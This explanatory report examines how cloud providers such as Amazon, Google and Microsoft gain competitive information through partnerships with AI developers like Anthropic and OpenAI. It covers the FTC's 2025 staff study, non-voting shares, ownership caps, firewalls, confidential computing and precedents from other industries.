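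The companies had 45 days to respond, and they continued to supply material until September 2024. The FTC asked for their agreements, the reasons behind them, and details of who had a say over matters such as product releases. It also asked for the companies' own analyses of the effect on competition, documents on the supply of chips and other inputs, and anything they had told other governments about the same subjects.

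The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, published on 17 January 2025, describes the partnerships as they were in late 2024. By the time it was published, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested $8 billion and $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The companies have since rewritten many of the terms.

The agency had to protect trade secrets, so staff blacked out names, the forms of revenue sharing and the size of discounts. They often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a certain feature. Readers can therefore learn that at least one cloud provider planned to train its models on answers from a partner's models, but not which of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had this plan.

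### Accounts, decisions and prices

Staff found that the cloud providers received more than the accounts any large investor expects to see. At least one could see weekly revenue trends and the number of customers for its partner's direct sales service. At least one contract required the developer to hand over financial and performance data, which one of the five companies called "very sensitive".

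A competitor could use such data to see which products were selling and copy those first. It could also use the developer's prices to avoid undercutting them by more than necessary. If a bank is choosing between two models and the developer has offered its model for $80, a competitor that does not know this might offer $70 to be safe. A competitor that knows could offer $79, and the bank would pay $9 more. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its cloud partners can see its pricing and terms.

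Anthropic's stock-market listing has made some of what its investors and suppliers learn less valuable, because a listed company publishes its revenue every quarter. Weekly figures and the prices individual customers pay remain private.

At least one partnership also gave the cloud provider advance notice of important decisions, and at least one let the provider's executives advise the developer. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until it gave up the seat in July 2024. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, sat on both companies' boards for more than three years before he left OpenAI's in March 2023. A company that knows when a competitor will launch a product can launch its own earlier or offer customers long contracts before the competitor's product is available.

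### What a reseller sees

Resale terms can have a similar effect. One cloud provider wrote in an internal document that it had sought "parity", meaning that its customers should get new models at the same time as the developer's direct customers, with the same features and in the same regions. It also wanted parity on prices, marketing and salespeople's pay. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a model on its own service before releasing it through its partner. A platform has to prepare in advance to sell a model on the day it comes out, so resellers with such terms probably learn the launch date early. The FTC's staff did not report how much notice the platforms had.

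Once a developer's model is on sale, the cloud platform records who uses it and how much. The FTC found that at least one cloud provider tracked how often customers chose its own models over others on its platform and used this data in business decisions. Supermarkets collect similar data on their own brands, and the FTC's study gives no indication that the practice broke a contract.

Amazon could also use its platform data to estimate the diversion ratio between Claude and Nova, which is missing from the calculations on pricing and foreclosure. When it cuts the price of Nova, it can count how many AWS customers move their work from Claude. It cannot see customers who buy directly from Anthropic, and they may behave differently. Even so, Amazon can estimate far better than Anthropic or an outside economist how much it would gain by steering customers away from Claude.

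Developers that sell through a cloud provider's platform are exposed to this too, even if the provider never invested in them. Microsoft had nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue by mid-2024, and it had invested in few of the companies that made them.

### Machines and chips

A company that rents out data centres knows how many machines each customer uses and when. A customer that runs a large block of chips without pause for weeks is probably training a new model. If the supplier also knows the customer's revenue, it can estimate how much the customer spends per dollar of sales, and so how far the customer could cut its prices before losing money.

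The documented use of this information is less aggressive. According to the FTC, one cloud provider called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". The provider expected to choose better chips, networks and data-centre designs because it knew what a leading developer would need. That would help it compete with other cloud companies, and would probably also benefit the developer, which needed the machines.

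Suppliers also learn about developers by designing chips with them. Anthropic advises Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip designer, on Trainium, Amazon's chip for training AI models. To make a chip run Claude faster, engineers need to know which calculations Claude spends its time on and where the current chip slows it down. Amazon can then use the improved chip for its own models and rent it to Anthropic's competitors. One participant in the study estimated that joint design had given its partner more performance per dollar. At least one cloud provider also pursued joint design to keep a major developer from training only on a competitor's chips.

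### Engineers, methods and answers

At least one partnership let employees of one company work inside the other, and some spent most of their time there. One of the five companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology and intellectual property. An agreement that restricts who reads a document doesn't remove what an engineer learned by spending a year helping to train a rival's model. Knowing about failed experiments may be as valuable as knowing about successful ones, because a competitor can avoid repeating them.

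Cloud providers wanted this knowledge. One described its partnerships as a bridge until its own model was competitive. Another feared that if it waited for its own models to mature, it would miss the chance to learn how to refine and secure them. Executives in a third case agreed that spending twice on generative AI made no sense when they already had a partner. Because of the redactions, it is unclear whether these were three companies or fewer.

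Microsoft's arrangement was the least secret. It did not have to copy OpenAI's technology secretly because it had bought a licence, which it still holds. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation".

The most direct way to turn a partner's work into a competing product is to train on its model's answers, a risk that may have worried OpenAI in its dispute with SpaceX. A model trained this way can gain skills for far less than the first developer spent to create them. The FTC found that at least one cloud provider had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. The provider thought this could speed up its development and help it judge the value of high-quality training data.

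This is the study's clearest example of a company planning to use what it received from a partner to build its own models. But staff discuss it under the heading of what the partnerships permit, which suggests that the developer had agreed. They do not report whether the provider carried out the plan. At least one developer also sought training data from its cloud partner's products.

### Why developers stay

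The rest of the staff's findings show why a developer that dislikes how its partner uses information would find it difficult to move its work elsewhere.

In multiple partnerships, the cloud providers held large stakes in the developers and rights to a share of their revenue. According to press accounts, these rights extended to sales the developer made without the provider's help. Some of the companies recognised in internal documents that a provider might one day buy its partner outright, although others were less receptive to the idea.

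Developers had also promised to spend billions on their investors' cloud services. One cloud company had claimed publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but staff found documents suggesting that several companies saw the two as linked. One list of reasons for a partnership put the chance of a large cloud contract first. Another provider noted that it risked little by building machines for its partner, because it could rent them to others or use them itself if the partner could not pay. A supplier that can reuse its machines this way also loses the least by cutting off a developer.

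Some partnerships restricted the developer's dealings with other cloud companies. OpenAI once had to use Azure exclusively, but that term has lapsed. Technical barriers to switching can last longer than contracts. Microsoft and OpenAI announced their partnership in July 2019, and changes to OpenAI's public code suggest that it was still moving to Azure 17 months later. Amazon's Trainium chips are available only through AWS and need their own software, so a developer that uses them and then leaves AWS has to rewrite some of its code as well as move its data. Cloud companies may also charge developers to move data out.

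In return, developers got discounted computing power. Some discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, and Google advertised 56% off some chips for customers who committed for three years. Staff did not ask what other large customers had negotiated privately, so they could not tell whether partners were getting a special price or the normal price for a very large order.

Staff also asked whether the partnerships might leave fewer chips and skilled researchers for other companies. One cloud provider complained internally that a few large customers with steep discounts were hoarding scarce chips. In 2023, one provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Skilled researchers are scarce too, and one company wrote that only a few groups understood how to train a large language model. Deals in 2024 had brought Microsoft the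 chief executive of Inflection, Google the chief executive of Character.AI, and Amazon the chief executive of Adept. Staff called it an open question whether the partnerships would concentrate talent in the same way.

### What the study leaves open

The study does not show that any cloud provider broke an agreement or used a partner's information to harm it. Staff wrote that they had not assessed whether anyone acted illegally, and that measuring the effect on competition would require evidence from companies outside the five. They described consequences throughout as things that could or might happen.

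The FTC also did not find out how cloud companies share the information they receive among their AI developers, investment teams and cloud teams, and it lists this as a question for later work. Without an answer, it is unclear whether internal barriers stop the person who sees Claude's weekly revenue from talking to the person who sets Nova's price, as they are meant to.

All five commissioners voted to publish the report, but two dissented from its fifth section, on possible consequences. Ferguson (2025) argued in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the industry, or even about those partnerships. He advised readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". But he also wrote that the agency must prevent large technology firms from controlling AI developers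 to blunt a competitive threat.

*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025) praised the FTC report's account of how the partnerships worked, but suggested a different topic for future study: whether contracts between these companies restrict free speech in consumer products. The FTC's chair, Lina Khan, took a stronger view of the risks. She said in the agency's announcement that the report showed how partnerships can create lock-in, deprive start-ups of inputs and reveal sensitive information.

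Ferguson was right that the staff had no evidence of lost sales, higher prices or abandoned research. But his objection applies less well to sensitive information than to the other two concerns. Staff had read the companies' documents and described what the cloud providers received, though how the providers used it is speculative.

### Companies that invest in start-ups they could copy

Research on older industries gives some idea of how common such misuse might be. Corporate venture investors are established companies that buy shares in start-ups, usually hoping to learn something as well as make money. *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital* (Ma, 2016) found that companies typically begin to invest after their own innovation has weakened and outside knowledge has become more valuable. The cloud provider that wanted a stopgap until its own model was ready fits this pattern.

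Investors seem to learn from the start-ups they fund. *Learning from Startups* (2009) followed 40 makers of telecommunications equipment and found that they created more knowledge of a kind that was new to them when they invested in a moderately diverse set of start-ups. But a company can learn from a start-up without cheating it, and many founders offer access to their technology because they want the investor's help.

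Founders still worry about theft. In *Swimming with sharks*, Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt (2008) studied funding rounds between 1979 and 2003 at 701 young companies in five technology industries, all able to attract professional investors, to learn when they chose an established company over a safer venture capital fund. Founders tended to accept the established company, the "shark" of the title, when it had resources they could not get elsewhere and when they could protect their own. They protected themselves mainly through secrecy and timing, which can mean waiting to take a corporate investor's money until there is less for it to copy.

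Frontier developers fit the first half of that result well. Anthropic, for example, needed chips, data centres and sales channels that no venture fund could supply. Anthropic fits the second half less well, because a company can't keep its computing use secret from the cloud provider that supplies it.

Katila and colleagues also interviewed corporate investors, some of whom preferred not to sit on the start-up's board. Directors have a legal duty to act in the company's interests, so staying off the board left these investors freer to pursue their own. The researchers quote a former head of the investment arm of Sun, a computer maker, who said that the interests of a corporation and a start-up are "seldom, if ever, aligned". Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board, which keeps it out of the board's discussions but also means that no Amazon executive owes Anthropic a director's duty.

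Investors who want to be chosen again have a reason to behave well. One told the researchers that, to reassure founders, his company kept its terms simple, avoided unusual rights to information and welcomed other corporate investors.

Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009), in *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, tested the fear of copying in another way, using a sample of 1,646 start-ups funded in the 1990s. Where the law protected inventions weakly, established companies were less likely to invest in start-ups whose inventions were aimed at their own industry than in other start-ups, but where protection was strong they were more likely to. The natural explanation is that an investor has to see an invention to judge it, and a founder who shows it to a competitor has little defence against copying where the law is weak.

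AI training methods resemble the weakly protected inventions because companies guard them mainly by keeping them secret. Two engineers can also discover the same trick independently, which makes copying hard to prove. On that basis, Google should have been an unlikely investor in Anthropic. Anthropic's need for computing power probably outweighed the danger that Google would copy its methods, as Katila and colleagues' result would predict.

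Both studies measure which investments took place, not how often investors copied what they saw. If founders turn away the investors they trust least, the partnerships that do form will involve few thefts even when the danger is real. The start-ups in the samples also depended heavily on each new investor. A company worth more than $1 trillion can bargain for better protection, although it also has more worth taking. Dushnitsky and Shaver suggest that their result may extend to research alliances and technology licences, which resemble the arrangements between cloud providers and developers more than a simple purchase of shares does.

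### Investors who back both sides

Venture capital funds used to back only one company in each market, partly because founders would not share their plans with someone who also advised a rival. The Los Angeles Times' *Venture capitalists break decades-old taboo by backing AI competitors* describes how that custom gave way as OpenAI and Anthropic raised money in early 2026. Sequoia Capital, an OpenAI investor since 2021, was expected to join Anthropic's funding round of more than $20 billion. Altimeter Capital, which had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever, planned to put more than $200 million into the same round. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, was negotiating a stake in Anthropic after backing OpenAI and xAI.

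Some investors arrived by accident. Iconiq, an Anthropic shareholder, received OpenAI shares when OpenAI bought one of its other companies, Statsig.

The funds argue in their defence that the companies serve different customers, with OpenAI selling mainly to consumers and Anthropic to software developers. This was only ever partly true, and it became less convincing as OpenAI promoted its coding tool and Claude became popular with consumers. The co-founder of Crosby, a legal AI company that shares an investor with the larger Harvey, said two companies compete if a customer who buys from one no longer needs the other. OpenAI and Anthropic increasingly compete by that definition.

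A venture fund has less reason than a cloud provider to misuse information because it does not sell a competing product. Suppose a fund owns 1% of OpenAI and 0.1% of Anthropic, and could move $1 billion of value from Anthropic to OpenAI by passing on a secret. It would gain $10 million on one stake and lose $1 million on the other. For a fund that manages billions of dollars, a net gain of $9 million is not worth a reputation that would keep founders away for years. Information is more likely to leak by accident, when a partner who knows one company's plans advises the other.

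Small shareholders may not learn much. OpenAI gives certain financial data only to investors who have put in more than a set amount, the Los Angeles Times reports, citing a person familiar with the matter. Larger funds sometimes assign a separate partner to each company and put an "invisible wall" between the partners. This doesn't always reassure founders. Andreessen Horowitz upset Ambience Healthcare, which it had already backed, when another of its funds invested in Abridge, a competitor. One of the firm's founders had to meet Ambience's managers to promise his support.

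Other investors still refuse to back competing developers. Khosla Ventures and Thrive Capital, both early or large backers of OpenAI, have not invested in Anthropic. This is easier for them because they already own part of one of the two leading companies. Both developers need more money than any single group of funds can provide, so they are less able to insist that their investors avoid the other.

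### When a neutral supplier joins a competitor

Developers also share information with suppliers that don't compete with any of them. Scale AI was one such supplier. It organises people who write and rank answers for AI training, slow work that developers often contract out. A developer has to tell the supplier which skills it wants to improve and what a good answer looks like, and a competitor could infer the model's current weaknesses from those instructions.

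In June 2025, Meta, which trains its own models, paid about $14 billion for 49% of Scale. The stake carried no votes, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead AI work at Meta. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to stop working with Scale. OpenAI was also reducing its work with Scale, but said it had started doing so before the deal.

No public evidence shows that Meta saw Google's or OpenAI's instructions, and Scale insisted that it remained independent. Google seems to have acted on the risk alone. That was sensible, because other companies could do the same work and a customer might never find out that a competitor had read its plans. Meta's shares in Scale carried no votes, but that gave customers little reassurance when Wang, who knew the business best, had moved to Meta. Meta may have accepted the loss of Scale's customers because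 it wanted Wang and his colleagues more than it wanted Scale's revenue.

Customers would find it harder to leave Hugging Face, which Nvidia agreed to buy in 2026, than to replace a data supplier. Developers use the site to publish AI models and data for others to download, and companies also keep private material there. A developer can switch data suppliers on its own, but a site for sharing models is useful mainly because so many others use it.

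Nvidia promised to keep Hugging Face open. The promise matters to other chip makers because CUDA, the software that many developers use to program Nvidia's chips, works only with those chips, according to the FTC. An owner of Hugging Face could make models written for CUDA easier to find and run than models adapted to AMD's chips. Customers should be able to tell whether Nvidia keeps its word, since anyone can check whether AMD's chips still work well with the site.

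Openness does less to limit what Nvidia could learn. A site can let everybody upload and download while its owner studies which models companies are testing, how quickly they abandon them and which chips they ask for. Outsiders can test whether the site is open, but they can't see who reads its records. Nvidia could use this information to plan its chips, or to offer a discount to a customer that is about to try a competitor's chips.

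## Non-voting shares, ownership caps and firewalls

Developers that take money from their competitors try to limit the influence and information those competitors get in return. A contract can withhold votes from an investor, keep it out of the boardroom, cap its shareholding and control which of its employees see the developer's information. Anthropic's filings describe the limits on votes and ownership in detail, but the limits on information are much harder for outsiders to see.

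### Shares without votes

Amazon was due to own 33.9% of Anthropic's Class N shares and Google 31.6% after the listing, according to Asianet Newsable's report on the November amendment. The cover of Anthropic's prospectus says these shares have no votes "except as otherwise required by law". Anthropic is a Delaware company, and Delaware law gives the holders of a class of shares their own vote on charter changes that would harm that class in particular. Such a change needs a majority of the class, so Amazon and Google, which hold about 65% between them, could block it together but not alone. This protects the value of their shares without giving them a say over Claude.

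Class N shares regain their votes when sold to an outsider. Without this rule Amazon would probably have to sell at a discount, because buyers pay less for shares that can never vote. Anthropic has roughly 7.6 billion Class A shares and 5.7 billion Class N shares. If Amazon sold all its 1.94 billion shares to outsiders, the buyers would hold about a fifth of the Class A votes.

That fifth would count for less than it seems while the founders agree with one another. Their single Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so a fifth of the Class A votes is only about a tenth of the total. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express. If they cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). The Class A holders would then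 in effect decide, and a fifth of their votes would be a powerful block, larger than the founders' personal holdings of about 1.7 billion shares, including some options. Amazon's lack of votes therefore matters most when Anthropic's founders are divided.

The founders' Class F share was a late addition. The Legal 500 compared seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first draft gave control only to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors. The Class F share has no expiry date, and thezvi reads the terms as ending the founders' control only once enough founders have left. thezvi also concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through Class E shares, which Rijo reports they lose if they go to work for a competitor. Amazon therefore can't gather these votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

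Amazon's agreement with the banks that ran the listing also blocks most sales of its Anthropic shares for up to 365 days after they were priced on 18 November, according to Protos' *Amazon cash burn accelerates as it waits to sell Anthropic shares*. Amazon may not lend the shares in the meantime, and any lender that accepts them as collateral must observe the same restrictions. These limits keep the votes dormant for now and prevent Amazon from ending its conflict of interest in 2026 by selling its stake.

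None of these terms limits the other ways an investor can put pressure on a developer. Anthropic still depends on Amazon and Google for computing hardware, sales and future funding. Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals that cannot be* quotes Anthropic's warning that these companies' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

### How Amazon owns 14.6% under a 12% cap

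Amazon could own 14.6% of Anthropic under a 12% cap probably because the contract calculates ownership from a larger total number of shares than the prospectus does. Press accounts of the contract don't specify which shares that total includes. The table shows what percentage Amazon's 1.94 billion shares represent under several ways of counting the total.

| Shares counted in the total | Total | Amazon's share |
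|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence after the listing | 13.3bn | 14.6% |
| Same, plus the shares Amazon's remaining notes would become | 14.8bn | 13.1% |
| Total at which Amazon would be exactly at its cap | 16.2bn | 12.0% |
| Fully diluted total | About 18bn | 10.8% |

If Amazon converted as many notes as the cap allowed, the contract must calculate the cap from a total of about 16.2 billion shares. That is more than the number of existing shares, so the total would have to include some that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those for other investors' notes and for employees. If the contract uses the fully diluted total instead, Amazon stopped a little short of its limit, so it has kept to the cap on either reading.

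Dilution from the listing can't explain the gap, because new shares reduce an existing holder's percentage and Amazon's would have been higher without them. The cap also seems to apply to the notes in particular. INDmoney, an investment platform, points out that Amazon described its notes as subject to an ownership cap in its June accounts. Amazon then held notes worth $97.9 billion and non-voting preferred stock worth $92.5 billion.

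Amazon can waive the cap, so it is less of a restraint than it sounds and is mainly for Amazon's own benefit. Amazon might want to stay under a percentage that would attract regulators or change how it reports the investment, but it hasn't given a reason. The same is true of Google, which can waive its own cap of 14.99%. Such a figure is usually meant to keep a shareholder just below 15%, where some laws begin to treat shareholders differently. Delaware, for example, restricts mergers between a company and anyone who holds 15% of its voting stock, although Class N shares would not count towards that.

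Google's stake rose from about 12.6% before the listing to 13.7% in the November amendment, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*, and then fell to 13.4% when Anthropic enlarged the offering. If Google invested the remaining $10 billion it has offered at the same $83 a share, it would own about 14.2%, so it is unlikely to reach its cap soon.

Neither cap limits how much the investor gains when Anthropic does well. At the early December price of about $111, Protos values Amazon's whole position at $386 billion. About $171 billion of that is in unconverted notes, which give Amazon nearly the same reason to treat Anthropic leniently as shares would.

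### Boards, observers and recusal

An investor that cannot vote may still want a board observer, who attends directors' meetings and usually receives the same papers as directors but has no vote. In the United States, an observer also generally has no director's duty to act in the company's interests. For a competitor, this is in some ways better than having a director, because it gets the information without the obligation. Anthropic gave Amazon neither a board seat nor an observer seat, according to Mint's *Explained*.

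OpenAI was less strict with Microsoft, which had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. When Microsoft gave up the seat, it lost its routine view of the board's discussions but kept its licence to OpenAI's technology and remained OpenAI's largest cloud supplier. Microsoft could learn more about what OpenAI planned to build from the licence and from OpenAI's orders for machines than from a quarterly board meeting.

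Companies whose directors have divided loyalties usually rely on recusal, in which the director leaves the meeting while the others discuss the conflicted matter. Recusal works well for a single transaction. For example, if OpenAI's board voted on a contract with Azure, a director who also sat on Microsoft's board could leave for half an hour. But when two companies compete across most of their business, nearly every agenda item raises the conflict. A director who left each time would be of little use, and one who stayed would hear things a competitor's director shouldn't know. Reid Hoffman's overlapping seats at Microsoft and OpenAI ended only when he left OpenAI's board.

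A developer can also decide which shareholders see its accounts. OpenAI requires a minimum investment for access to some financial data. This keeps figures from leaking through small shareholders, but it doesn't keep them from competitors such as Microsoft and Amazon, which are among its largest investors. Denying the data to investors with stakes in rival developers would protect OpenAI better, but it would also exclude Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, which own shares in Anthropic and supply things that OpenAI needs.

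### How a firewall works

A firewall is a set of rules and technical controls that keep information received by one part of a company from staff in another part. Amazon needs to know a good deal about Anthropic to serve it, and the firewall is meant to keep that knowledge from the people who build and price Amazon's Nova models.

If Amazon and Anthropic wanted to set up a firewall, they would begin by listing the information to protect. Anthropic's customer list, prices, launch dates and training schedule are obvious entries, but forecasts and totals are harder to classify. Even if an AWS forecast of how many Trainium chips it needs next spring doesn't mention Anthropic, anyone who reads it can work out Anthropic's plans if Anthropic uses most of those chips. Adding forecasts and totals to the list would address this, though the list would then cover so much of AWS's ordinary paperwork that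 employees might stop taking it seriously.

The companies would then name the people who may see the protected information, since some AWS staff need it to schedule Anthropic's machines and bill customers who buy Claude. The list would go out of date as people changed jobs. An engineer who spent a year helping Anthropic and then joined Amazon's Nova team would take what she had learned with her. Amazon could make her wait six months before moving, which would make a launch date worthless, but she would still remember a training method.

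Next, Amazon would put the protected information in separate systems that Nova's staff cannot open. Administrators can usually still open them, and finance departments tend to combine figures from across the company. One exported spreadsheet in a shared folder would defeat the separation.

Amazon would also log every time someone opened a protected file. Logs discourage idle browsing and help investigators after a leak, but they do not record what employees tell each other in conversation. Misuse is also hard to detect from logs, because a scheduler who opens Anthropic's file forty times a day to do her job would leave the same log as one who was also passing on what she read.

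An outside monitor could check all of this by testing the systems, interviewing staff and reporting to Anthropic or a regulator. The monitor could confirm that the rules exist more easily than it could find out whether Amazon managers who cut the price of Nova had seen Claude's sales figures or had guessed. A monitor whom Amazon chose and paid would also have a reason to avoid upsetting Amazon.

The last element is a penalty. To deter a company motivated only by money, the penalty has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of being caught. If Amazon could gain $854 million by misusing Anthropic's information, as in the earlier example, and a monitor had a one in ten chance of noticing, the penalty would need to be more than $8.5 billion. Few private contracts include a penalty close to that size. Anthropic's right to leave its $110 billion commitment after a material breach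 might be as large a penalty, but only if Anthropic could prove the breach and had an alternative to Amazon.

Firewalls are weakest among senior managers, who oversee the teams that a firewall separates. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, is responsible for the cloud business that serves Anthropic, the investment in Anthropic and the budget for Nova, and he can't do that without knowing roughly how each is going. An executive below him also has overlapping responsibilities. In December 2025 Amazon put Peter DeSantis in charge of both its Nova models and its chip designers, who work with Anthropic on Trainium.

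Amazon could reduce the problem by showing its top managers only old or combined figures, but whoever decides who waits when chips run short needs current figures. A rule fixed in advance would help more here than secrecy. If the contract entitled Anthropic to its reserved machines before Nova's researchers could have any, what that person knew would matter less.

It isn't clear whether Anthropic's contracts include such a rule or any firewall. Rijo's inventory of the 33 exhibits to the S-1 lists financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, as well as a chip lease. It lists no cloud contract with Amazon or Google, which would normally contain rules on shortages and confidential information. The FTC also left open how the cloud companies separate their teams internally.

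### Firewalls in other industries

The best-documented example of a company that promised to behave well towards rivals it served is Live Nation, the largest concert promoter in the United States. In 2010 it merged with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller. Venues and rival promoters sold tickets through Ticketmaster, so the merged company could see how well their shows were doing. It could also withhold its own tours from venues that chose another ticket seller.

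The US Justice Department allowed the merger under a court decree that was to last ten years. The decree barred the company from punishing venues for using a different ticket seller and from giving ticketing clients' data to employees whose main job was promoting concerts, managing artists or running venues. Executives who oversaw the whole company had a different main job, so the rule didn't stop them from receiving the data. A firewall at Amazon would have the same gap.

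In December 2019 the department accused Live Nation of repeatedly breaking the ban on threats and retaliation over several years. Live Nation disputed this, and the two sides settled before a judge ruled on it. The court extended the decree to the end of 2025 and added an independent monitor and a penalty of $1 million for each violation. In May 2024 the department sued to separate Ticketmaster from Live Nation and again accused the company of threatening venues.

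The 2019 accusations against Live Nation concerned retaliation, not breaches of the data rules. The firewall may have worked, or outsiders may have been unable to see it fail. A promoter may never find out that its sales figures have leaked, whereas a venue knows when it has lost concerts, though it may be too frightened to complain. Even the retaliation took most of a decade to bring to court, because Live Nation could always give another reason for sending a tour elsewhere. A cloud provider could likewise give another reason for supplying fewer chips to a developer that had signed with a competitor.

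UnitedHealth's purchase of Change Healthcare led to a court case partly about whether firewalls could be trusted. UnitedHealth owns the largest health insurer in the United States, and Change ran a network that carried claims between doctors and insurers, including UnitedHealth's rivals. The Justice Department sued in February 2022 to stop the deal, partly because UnitedHealth could have used the claims to learn how rival insurers designed their plans. UnitedHealth answered that its services business, Optum, already kept rival insurers' data behind firewalls, and that those customers would leave if it misused their data.

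In September 2022 Judge Carl Nichols ruled for UnitedHealth. He required it to sell Change's claims-editing business, which competed with a UnitedHealth business, but he was not persuaded that UnitedHealth would misuse rivals' data. He gave weight to its executives' testimony, its existing policies and the damage that misuse would do to Optum.

The ruling was a prediction, and the government had the burden of proving it wrong before the deal had happened. It is therefore weaker evidence for firewalls than a record of one passing an audit. The argument about customers leaving also applies less well to Anthropic. An insurer that lost faith in Optum could take its business elsewhere, but Anthropic must pay Amazon its minimum unless it can show a material breach.

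The failure that became public after the merger was a data breach unrelated to rival insurers. In February 2024 criminals broke into Change's systems and stole data on about 190 million people. Firewalls between colleagues do not stop outside attackers, and a company that handles many competitors' data is an attractive target.

Amazon's most relevant record comes from its online shop, where it sells its own goods beside those of independent sellers and can see their sales. Amazon had an internal policy against using individual sellers' data to compete with them, and in July 2019 one of its lawyers told the US Congress that the company did not do this. In April 2020 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing former employees and company documents, that staff had looked at such data when developing Amazon's own products. Amazon said this would break its policy and opened an internal investigation.

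One of the newspaper's examples shows how a definition can fail. Amazon's policy allowed staff to use combined data from several sellers. But in a report on a car-trunk organiser, the small company that made it, Fortem, accounted for 99.95% of the sales, so combining its figures with the remaining 0.05% hid nothing. A report on all the outside models sold through AWS would have the same flaw if most of the sales were Claude's.

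The European Commission investigated the same practice and was concerned about software as well as employees, because Amazon fed sellers' data into the automated systems that ran its retail business. In December 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Amazon not to use independent sellers' non-public data in its competing retail business, whether through its staff or its automated tools. The commitments last five years. A monitoring trustee checks compliance and reports to the Commission, which can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual worldwide revenue for a breach without proving that it broke competition law.

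Amazon's revenue in 2022 was $514 billion, so the maximum fine was then about $51 billion. A fine of that size would deter Amazon from seeking an $854 million gain even if Amazon had only a 2% chance of being caught, although regulators rarely impose the maximum. The trustee's reports go to the Commission rather than the public, so sellers can't use them to check whether Amazon is complying. The commitments apply only to Amazon's European shops, so they give no comparable protection to developers that sell models through AWS.

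### Running a model in a rival's data centre

Firewalls depend on employees obeying rules, and encryption can stop some employees who would break them. The most valuable thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model answers. Anyone who copies Claude's weights has a working copy of Claude. Claude runs in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its weights are on machines owned by Anthropic's competitors.

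Ordinary encryption scrambles data while it is on a disk or moving between machines, which protects it from a thief who steals the disk or taps the cable. If the provider holds the keys, encryption protects the data much less well from the provider's own staff, because an insider with the right permissions can unscramble it.

A developer can instead keep the encryption keys in hardware it controls. The provider's machines must then request a key each time they load the model, and the developer can refuse. This protects stored copies, including any left behind after a contract ends. But chips need the unencrypted weights to run the model, so someone who controls the machine could in principle read them from its memory while the model is running.

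Confidential computing is meant to close that gap. The processor keeps the model encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, so even the software the provider uses to run the machine can read only scrambled data. Before sending the key that decrypts the model, the developer checks that the chip is genuine and protected. The chip produces a signed statement of what code it is running, and the developer compares the signature with one that the chip's maker vouches for. If the provider has changed the code, the statement doesn't match what the developer expects, and the developer keeps the key.

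The developer still has to trust the maker of the chip. That is reasonable when the chip comes from Intel, AMD or Nvidia and the machine belongs to Amazon, because two companies would have to cooperate to cheat. It is less reassuring when Amazon or Google designed the chip, as with Trainium and Google's AI chips, because the company vouching for the chip is then also the one the developer is trying to keep out.

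Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025 academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000, placed between the processor and its memory, to extract secrets from protected Intel and AMD machines. Chip makers generally don't design their products to defend against such attacks, because they assume the data centre is secure. A cloud provider's own staff can enter the building, but they would still need to tamper with machines without colleagues noticing, so the risk is serious for the most valuable weights and small for ordinary business data.

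Even with encryption, the provider can see when a large training run begins and can switch the machines off. When a provider resells Claude on its own platform, its systems have to receive customers' questions and deliver the answers. Confidential computing could hide these from the provider's staff, but only if the provider built its platform that way. Otherwise, only the contract stops the provider from training its own model on the answers.

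A developer can avoid some of this exposure by running its own machines. Reuters reports that Anthropic, which had relied only on the cloud, is moving to also lease dedicated data centres and chips directly. But its minimum spending commitments to Amazon and Google run into the 2030s, so much of its computing will probably stay in their data centres for years.

### What the cloud companies promise

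The promises that cloud companies advertise most prominently protect their customers. Amazon tells users of Bedrock, its platform for AI models, that it doesn't share their questions and answers with the companies that made the models or train its own models on them. Microsoft and Google make similar promises about business customers' data. Anthropic is therefore not supposed to see the data of a bank that uses Claude through Bedrock. The promise protects Anthropic less, although if Amazon keeps its word, it won't train its own models on Claude's answers.

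Microsoft went further in the AI access principles it published in February 2024, saying it would not use non-public information from the training, building or use of developers' models on Azure to compete with those models. This is almost exactly what a developer would want a firewall to achieve, but it is a company policy with no equivalent of the European trustee or the 10% fine.

Outside checks exist, mostly for security. Cloud companies pay accounting and certification firms to test their controls against published standards, and customers can read the resulting reports. Amazon also paid the security company NCC Group to review the design of Nitro, the system that runs its newer servers. NCC Group's 2023 report supported Amazon's claim that its employees have no way to log in to those servers and read customers' data. The report is useful evidence about one way an insider might reach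 a model's weights, but it covers only Amazon's design at the time of the review, and Amazon chose what NCC Group would examine.

Customers can do some checking themselves. Google offers a log of the times its staff accessed a customer's content, and Microsoft lets customers approve such access before it happens. In both cases the provider's own system produces the record. These tools cover the customer's content and reveal little about access to the records a provider creates for itself, such as how many chips Anthropic rented last month or how many AWS customers moved from Claude to Nova. A security auditor has no reason to ask who in the company read those records.

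## How competition authorities treat minority stakes

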